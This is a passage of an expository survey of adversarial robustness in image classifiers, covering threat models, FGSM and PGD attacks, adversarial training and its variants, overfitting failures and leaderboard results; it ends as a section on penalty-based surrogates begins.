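# Adversarial robustness from the structure of the optimisation problem, and how such defences hold up under stronger attacks

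## Worst-case perturbations, attacks and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual illustration, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. A model is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct under every change up to a stated size.

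Finding the most damaging of all permitted changes is an optimisation problem. Defending the model adds an outer problem, which is to find a model on which even that change does little damage. Much of the work on defences exploits this nested structure. Adversarial training runs the search during training and trains the model on the results. Other methods restrict the model to make the search easier, or compute a provable upper limit on the damage. Many defences withstood the attacks in the papers that introduced them but later failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

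### Early results

The problem arose early in spam and malware filtering, because some inputs come from people trying to evade the filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Adding objects to a PDF is easy but deleting them tends to corrupt it, so the attack could only raise the counts. It followed the gradient of the detector's score, which lists how fast the score changes with each part of the input. Whenever a step exceeded the limit on added keywords, the attack moved the input back to the edge of the permitted region. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector whose threshold allowed false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files.

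Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change, by Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label while every pixel stayed within its valid range. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to people, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. A relatively large share of the examples also fooled networks with other designs or other training images, so an attacker may not need the target model.

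Ordinary testing misses worst-case perturbations because random noise rarely produces them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A deliberate search can find it, so adversarial analysis is useful even where nobody expects an attacker.

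### Threat models, norms and budgets

A claim that a classifier is robust can be checked only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change and by how much. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence and expect attackers to stay within it too. If a defence is claimed to be robust to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

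An attacker may aim for any wrong answer or for a particular one (a targeted attack). *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) distinguishes levels of attacker knowledge, from white-box, where the attacker has the model and full details of its defences, through grey-box and black-box to no-box, where the attacker has neither knowledge nor direct access. White-box evaluation became the norm because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defence may therefore keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, but not its design.

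For images, researchers usually express the permitted change as a limit on a norm, a measure of the size of the perturbation δ that the attacker adds to the input x. Two norms dominate:

- The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is ordinary Euclidean length.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm allowed. Its usual values are for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet that most robustness papers use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, at much higher resolution. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, sets the l-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet,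 and the l2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations. The l-infinity budget allows all 3,072 colour values of an image to change by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. The l2 budget allows a single value to change by half its range, which is far more than 8/255. Robustness under one norm therefore does not by itself imply robustness under the other.

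*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image discards anything finer. The perturbation budgets now in use are several times larger and rest on a looser criterion, that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed region. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch the resulting images almost perfectly, and that results on tiny CIFAR-10 images do not generalise to higher resolutions. However, an attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that fool both it and the classifier.

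A norm also doesn't describe most real attackers. Someone writing a malicious PDF cares whether the file still works, not how many keywords they have added. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A model that withstands the small changes may still fail under realistic ones, so passing the test is a minimum requirement.

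### The min-max objective

Training a classifier ordinarily means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make the average of a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a model with weights θ gives a low score to the correct label y of input x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker act before the loss is computed, and this gives the objective

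min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

where E stands for the average over inputs and their labels. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with decisions that must hold up under the worst case.

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem. With the weights fixed, it finds the allowed perturbation of each input that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that make these worst-case losses small on average. If the worst-case loss at an input is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the model there, whatever method the attacker uses. That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem exactly, because a search that stops short of the true maximum underestimates the worst-case loss. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*,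 adversarial training in practice therefore minimises a lower bound on the quantity it is meant to control. The outer problem also needs a gradient with respect to the weights, and Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss near x by a straight-line approximation. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small perturbation then changes the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and under an l-infinity budget each term is independent of the others. The best choice for each is to move the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

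x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The attack takes little compute because it needs only one gradient. But it is only as good as the linear approximation, and a network's loss can curve considerably within the budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient at each new point:

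xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For the l-infinity norm, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. For the l2 norm, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it grows longer. The method is called descent, even though its steps are meant to increase the loss, because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. PGD often starts at a random point in the region, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the best result.

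Restarts also give some idea of how close PGD comes to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar loss values and no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that the runs could have missed an isolated, much higher peak.

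### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly, takes no account of an attacker. Three other quantities do:

- Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It is the quantity of interest, and for networks of useful size it is usually unknown.
- Attacked accuracy is the share still correct after particular attacks have done their work.
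- Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists, that is, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

On the same test inputs and under the same threat model they always stand in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

The left-hand inequality holds because a correct prediction with a valid proof is robust by definition. The right-hand one holds because a robust prediction survives every attack, including those actually run. The definition of certified accuracy must include correctness as a separate condition, because a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, a model that is confidently wrong may have a certificate for its wrong answer. Some certificates rely on random sampling and hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, so the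 left-hand inequality carries the same small risk of failing.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 35 of the 90, and a proof of robustness succeeds for 40. Robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 55%. For the remaining 15 images, neither the attack nor the proof succeeded. An attack that nobody has tried might still break some of them. *SoK*, a survey of certified defences by Li, Xie and Li (2020), explains that a proof can fail either because the input is not robust or because the proof method is too loose to establish that it is.

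Papers often report accuracy under attack as "robust accuracy", and so does RobustBench. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that run without tuning, and records a lower figure if another attack finds one. In 2021, the top model in its CIFAR-10 table had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% under AutoAttack, and a further attack lowered the second figure to 66.56%. More attacks can only lower such a figure, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds, arguing that certificates often badly understate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification. That is a fair reason to rank models by attack, but for someone who has to rely on a model, a weak attack that overstates its robustness is a more serious problem than a loose certificate that understates it.

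### A case where both bounds meet

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. For example, a classifier with three input values, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and offset b = −0.9 answers "positive" when w·x + b is above zero. The input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), whose true class is positive, has a score, here called the margin, of 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

An attacker with l-infinity budget ε lowers the margin most by moving each input value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the margin by ε times the size of the weight, so the total loss is (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε and the worst margin is 0.3 − 3.5ε. At ε = 0.08 the worst margin is 0.02. No allowed perturbation can lower it further, so the calculation certifies that the prediction holds. At ε = 0.1 the worst margin is −0.05, and the attack produces the adversarial example (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). The worst margin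 reaches zero at ε = 0.3/3.5, about 0.086. FGSM finds the worst point in a single step here because the score is linear, which makes its linear approximation exact. Goodfellow and colleagues note the same of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Under an l2 budget the worst margin is 0.3 − ε‖w‖₂, and with ‖w‖₂ ≈ 2.29 the prediction holds up to an ε of about 0.131. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) uses this form of the margin.

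In the same example, a weak attack might change only the first input value, which leaves a margin of 0.3 − 2ε. For a simple but loose certificate, one could note that three values, each moving by at most ε, make a perturbation of Euclidean length at most √3·ε, and then apply the l2 formula. This gives a valid lower bound on the margin of about 0.3 − 3.97ε.

| Budget ε | Loose lower bound on the margin | Exact worst margin | Margin after the weak attack |
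|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | −0.017 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | −0.097 | −0.050 | 0.10 |

At a perturbation limit of 0.08, the prediction is robust, but the loose proof fails to show it. An adversarial example exists at 0.10, which the weak attack fails to find. Random noise would also be a poor test, because only about one in 384 perturbations drawn uniformly from the region allowed at 0.10 flips the prediction.

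With three inputs, the attacker needs a sizeable ε. But the margin shrinks by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs if their average size stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens in MNIST's 784-pixel images. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

### Why deep networks are harder

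A deep network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear step, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network is linear and behaves like the example. But a perturbation can switch units on or off, and each switch changes the effective weights and therefore the direction in which the attacker should move. With k units there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. No single formula covers them all, and computing the exact worst case is intractable in general. The alternatives are to search for the worst case, which may stop too early, or to solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose solution bounds that of the original, though the bound may be too loose.

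Biggio and colleagues ran into the first difficulty in their PDF experiments. Neural networks at first appeared much more robust than the other detectors because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the attack became considerably more successful against the same networks.

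Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, whether by accident or by design. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues regard evaluation without adaptive attacks as being of very limited use, because standard attacks and their settings were developed around earlier defences and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

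## Training against the worst case an attack can find

Adversarial training replaces the exact inner maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network, with the best perturbation an attack finds. The trained model has no proof of robustness, and how well it withstands new attacks depends largely on how well the training attack searched for perturbations.

### The training loop

One update of the weights goes as follows:

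1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
3. With the weights fixed, take K steps of PGD to raise the loss on each image.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and take an ordinary training step.

The attack on the next batch targets the updated weights, so the network cannot simply memorise a fixed set of perturbed images. An update with K attack steps needs K + 1 gradient computations, while ordinary training needs one, so training with seven-step PGD takes roughly eight times as much computation.

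Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 for MNIST. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region and move along it. They saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a fresh random start the next time it comes up in training.

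Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A robust classifier has to put the whole region around each training image on the right side of its decision boundary, rather than just the image itself, and that takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same digit for every image, although networks of the same size learned to classify accurately under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

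### How good the search is

The case for PGD rests on the experiment that started it from 100,000 random points per image and found that the end points had similar loss values. The end points were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the region, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. The region around an image therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height, with fairly high loss between them. Adversarial training made these peaks much lower but did not remove them.

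This experiment only partly supports the conjecture that PGD can stand in for every gradient-based attack, because it compares PGD with itself on a single loss. Attacks that follow the gradient of a different loss do somewhat better. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports a network that kept 45.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD but only 43.6% under ten steps of an attack with another objective. Such attacks can succeed without reaching a higher peak of the original loss, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the conjecture. But accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness by a few points even when PGD works as intended.

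The number of attack steps used in training is also a compromise. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The attacks found their best results at different steps for different images, usually after AutoAttack's default limit. Training attacks of seven or ten steps stop far short of that limit.

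### The first results and later attacks

The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 fall steadily as the attack on the same network gets stronger:

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. An attacker who had only an independently trained copy of the robust CIFAR-10 network did much less damage, reducing the robust network's accuracy to 64.2%.

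Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to attack them. Later attacks reduced the networks' accuracy under attack to about 88% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. These losses are small for the field, where new attacks have often cut a defence's accuracy from high to nearly zero.

The MNIST result depends partly on the images. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the robust network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three compared every pixel with a threshold and set everything below it to zero. An attacker cannot push a pixel over the threshold if it starts below it by more than the budget. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so thresholding them loses little information, which is not true of colour photographs. Thresholding alone did not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built it into a network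 by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the network on every test image.

### The TRADES loss

In this scheme the network trains only on perturbed images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a different loss in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. Some inputs it gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each group:

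L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) gives the probability the model assigns to each class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of class probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the model's probabilities within the budget, whether or not the model classified the clean image correctly, so its inner maximisation doesn't use the label. A larger β generally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

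The inner search starts from a slightly perturbed copy of the clean image. At the clean image, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so an attack that started there would never move.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

The fourth step of the training loop takes something for granted. The trainer wants to lower the worst-case loss

φ(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

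but the update uses the gradient of L at one perturbation, as if that perturbation would stay the worst after the weights move. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, says when this is legitimate. It requires the set of allowed perturbations to be compact, which a norm budget ensures. The loss must also be differentiable in the weights for every perturbation, with a gradient that varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If the weights then move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

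φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of L at that perturbation, and the update in the training loop is correct.

ReLU networks don't satisfy the smoothness condition, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless in practice, since the kinks form a set of measure zero, so training will almost never land exactly on one.

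A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima and stops early. Mądry and colleagues replied that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the update still lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region. This argument does not cover the rest of the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to approximate solutions, but notes that training seems to work against the kind of perturbation it uses. Liang and colleagues warn that when the inner solution is far from optimal, its gradient can move the outer optimisation in the wrong direction.

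Even an exact solution may not be enough. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary from the theorem that stepping against the gradient of L at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss, however small the step is. One of them, Volkan Cevher, gives a very simple example in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The model has a single weight θ, the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so all of them tie for the worst. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and a training step of size η moves the weight to −η, which raises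 the worst-case loss from 0 to η.

In that example θ = 0 was already the best possible weight, so no step could have improved the worst case. With two weights, the update can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (1, 2) at one and (1, −2) at the other. If the attack returns the first, a step of size η against its gradient lowers the loss there by 5η but raises the loss at the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would have lowered both losses by η.

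The corollary's proof contains a subtle mistake. It shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. If this loss were smooth, moving the opposite way would lower it, but a maximum over tied perturbations has a kink, where the loss can rise in both directions.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi collects several adversarial examples for the same input and searches for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. The average in the example above is such a combination.

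It is less clear how often the problem arises in real training. Exact ties must be rare in a large network, but the experiment with 100,000 starts found many separate peaks of almost equal height, and a training step of ordinary size can easily change which of them is highest. In Latorre and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values across each batch. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Many practical image classifiers are networks of this kind, so although the counterexample removes a justification for adversarial training, it does not yet provide a better method.

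### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues object to the loss rather than the gradient. The attacker and defender care about classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because it jumps between these values, it has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses cross-entropy, a smooth loss that, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the classification error. This suits the defender, because reducing an upper bound to zero also reduces the error to zero. But an attacker who increases the same upper bound may not cause any error.

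In a ten-class example adapted from theirs, one perturbation leaves the model with a probability of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for another and 0.10 for each of the rest. Another gives 0.49 to the correct class, 0.51 to a wrong one and zero to the others. The cross-entropy is about 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first, even though only the second changes the prediction.

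Their alternative, the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), works with margins. For each wrong class j it searches for the perturbation that maximises

f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

which is the model's score for class j minus its score for the correct class y. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. A positive margin means the model has made a mistake. If the true maximum over all wrong classes is zero or less, no adversarial example exists. This reformulation is exact, whereas cross-entropy is only a substitute. The defender goes on minimising cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

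The guarantee assumes an exact solution to each search, but for a deep network BETA uses gradient steps, as PGD does. BETA also needs a search for every wrong class, so with the same number of steps it computes nine times as many gradients as PGD on CIFAR-10 and would compute 999 times as many on ImageNet.

Used as an attack, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on nine of the strongest models on RobustBench, although AutoAttack takes more steps. But one of AutoAttack's components, a targeted attack, was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger on all nine models with the same number of steps, so it is hard to credit the result to BETA's formulation alone.

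Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and a budget of 8/255. They tested each model's best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and its last checkpoint. APGD is a variant of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Trained with | Clean accuracy (best) | Under 10-step PGD (best → last) | Under APGD (best → last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 42.64% → 1.49% | 41.56% → 0.00% |
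| 10-step PGD | 83.71% | 46.74% → 39.90% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.85% → 42.31% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| 10-step BETA | 85.37% | 45.67% → 45.39% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
| 20-step BETA | 82.11% | 49.96% → 48.67% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD have almost the same robust accuracy under APGD. Twenty-step BETA gains about a point, but its attacks use roughly 18 times as many gradients as ten-step PGD and it loses some clean accuracy. TRADES scores higher than PGD training under the weaker attack but lower under the stronger one. BETA's clearest advantage is at the last checkpoints, where the other methods have lost accuracy and BETA has lost hardly any.

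### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM needs only two gradients per update, which makes it attractive for large datasets. But at some point during training, accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero, often within a single pass over the data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even jumps. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it can't be detected from FGSM accuracy alone.

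The FGSM row in the table above has the same pattern. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 42.6% to 1.5% between the two checkpoints, while accuracy under FGSM stayed at 94%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had seen an equally extreme case in a wide CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, which scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a warning sign, because a working attack makes images harder to classify.

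The network has learned to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. FGSM moves the full distance ε in one step, in a direction that increases the loss at the clean image. Training can bend the loss so that it peaks halfway along that path and falls again by the end. FGSM then lands on a harmless point, while an attack that takes shorter steps finds the peak. This is called gradient masking, and here it is an unintended result of training.

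At small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD, and Mądry and colleagues considered it a reasonable training attack there. For larger budgets there are several remedies:

- Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast is better than free* (2020), start FGSM from a random point, which makes the failure less likely at common budgets. They also run PGD on a few training images from time to time and stop when accuracy under it collapses.
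- Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), add a penalty when the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random nearby point disagree in direction. This keeps the loss nearly linear, which is what FGSM assumes.
- Taking more steps usually avoids the problem, at a correspondingly higher cost.

The occasional PGD check costs so little that there is no good reason to train with a one-step attack without it.

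### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower failure, which *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described. Training usually lowers the learning rate, the size of each weight update, at a few set points. Accuracy under attack on test images jumps just after the first reduction, then declines for the rest of training, while accuracy under attack on the training images keeps improving. In Robey and colleagues' run with ten-step PGD, the learning rate first fell at epoch 100 (the hundredth pass over the training set), and test accuracy under attack peaked soon afterwards.

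The problem barely shows in clean accuracy, which slipped in that run from 83.7% at the best checkpoint to 83.2% at the last, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 46.7% to 39.9%. The PGD attack still works on this network, unlike FGSM in catastrophic overfitting, but the network's robustness on its training images carries over less and less to new ones.

The size of the decline is uncertain in this case. Under APGD, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, from 44.4% to 42.6%. APGD is normally the stronger attack, but at the last checkpoint plain PGD reduced accuracy further, to below 40%. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy under any single attack, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

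The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring accuracy under attack on held-out images during training and keeping the checkpoint where it peaks. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched the gains claimed for nearly all later refinements, including TRADES. A comparison of training methods can therefore mislead if it uses the last checkpoint of one and the best checkpoint of another. Researchers have also reduced robust overfitting by perturbing the weights during training, smoothing the model's outputs or weights, and adding training data.

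Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy, and cite BETA's stable last checkpoints as evidence. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but come from one small network on one dataset. Adding data or smoothing the weights also reduces robust overfitting while keeping cross-entropy, which suggests that the attacker's loss is at most part of the cause.

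### More data and larger models

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and learning to be robust on new images seems to take more data than learning to be accurate on them. Many recent defences therefore add images from a generative model trained to imitate the dataset. Robey and colleagues list AutoAttack results for such defences. *Improving robustness using generated data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reached 63.4% with a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers at ten times the usual width. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a better generator and reached 67.3% with the same architecture and 70.7% with a WideResNet-70-16, which is deeper and wider. Better data and a larger network each seem to add three to four points here, although the two papers may also differ in other training details.

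Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how far this can go in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained many models on CIFAR-10 and fitted formulas that predict accuracy under AutoAttack from model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They found that earlier leading models had used computing power inefficiently, for instance because the networks were too large for the amount of training they received. Their best model, which balanced these factors better, reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

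The same formulas predict that accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, and that approaching that ceiling by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation. This is a long extrapolation from models with accuracy in the low 70s or below, and a new training method could change the curve. But Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% as well. Some perturbations within 8/255 alter these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits, so part of the predicted ceiling may come from the benchmark's assumption that no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

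### The leaderboard and the cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The newest of the 186 dates from 2024, so the leaderboard appears to have received no newer models by July 2026, and it may be missing a stronger defence. The last column of the table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between the robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes.

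| Dataset and budget | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under AutoAttack | Average clean-accuracy difference, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.5 points |

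All four leading models use MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024. The method suppresses small variations in the internal features of a network that has already gone through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget, accuracy under attack has risen from about 45% to 75% since 2017. The best model still misclassifies 6.4% of clean test images, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify at least another 18%.

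Papers on robust training rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored, and Bunzel argues that this hides how much clean accuracy robust training loses from anyone deciding whether to deploy such a model. Compared with the best ordinary classifier for each dataset, the average loss ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but the ordinary classifiers often have more modern architectures. Comparing models with matched architectures is fairer, though for 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel had to use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

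These figures still mix results from different training procedures, since Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources rather than retraining the models. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity budget also had extra training data. Where the ordinary model had none, the comparison probably understates how much accuracy is lost by training for robustness.

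Robust models give up less clean accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, the robust models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, about 25 points below the best ordinary classifier of that year. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, and the gap was just under 14 points.

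## Reshaping the problem so that the worst case is easier to find

Adversarial training searches the network's loss surface as it is, and the more that surface bends within the allowed perturbations, the more gradient steps the search needs. Another family of defences changes the problem so that a short search comes close to the true maximum or a formula replaces the search. Some of these changes come with proofs, while others only save computation. They also risk gradient masking.

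### A penalty in place of the budget

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker move an input any distance but charge for it. For an input x₀ with label y, they replace the worst-case loss with the surrogate

φ(θ, x₀) = max over x of [ L(θ, x, y) − γ‖x − x₀‖² ]

A large γ makes distance expensive and keeps the attacker close to x₀, so it plays the part of a small budget.

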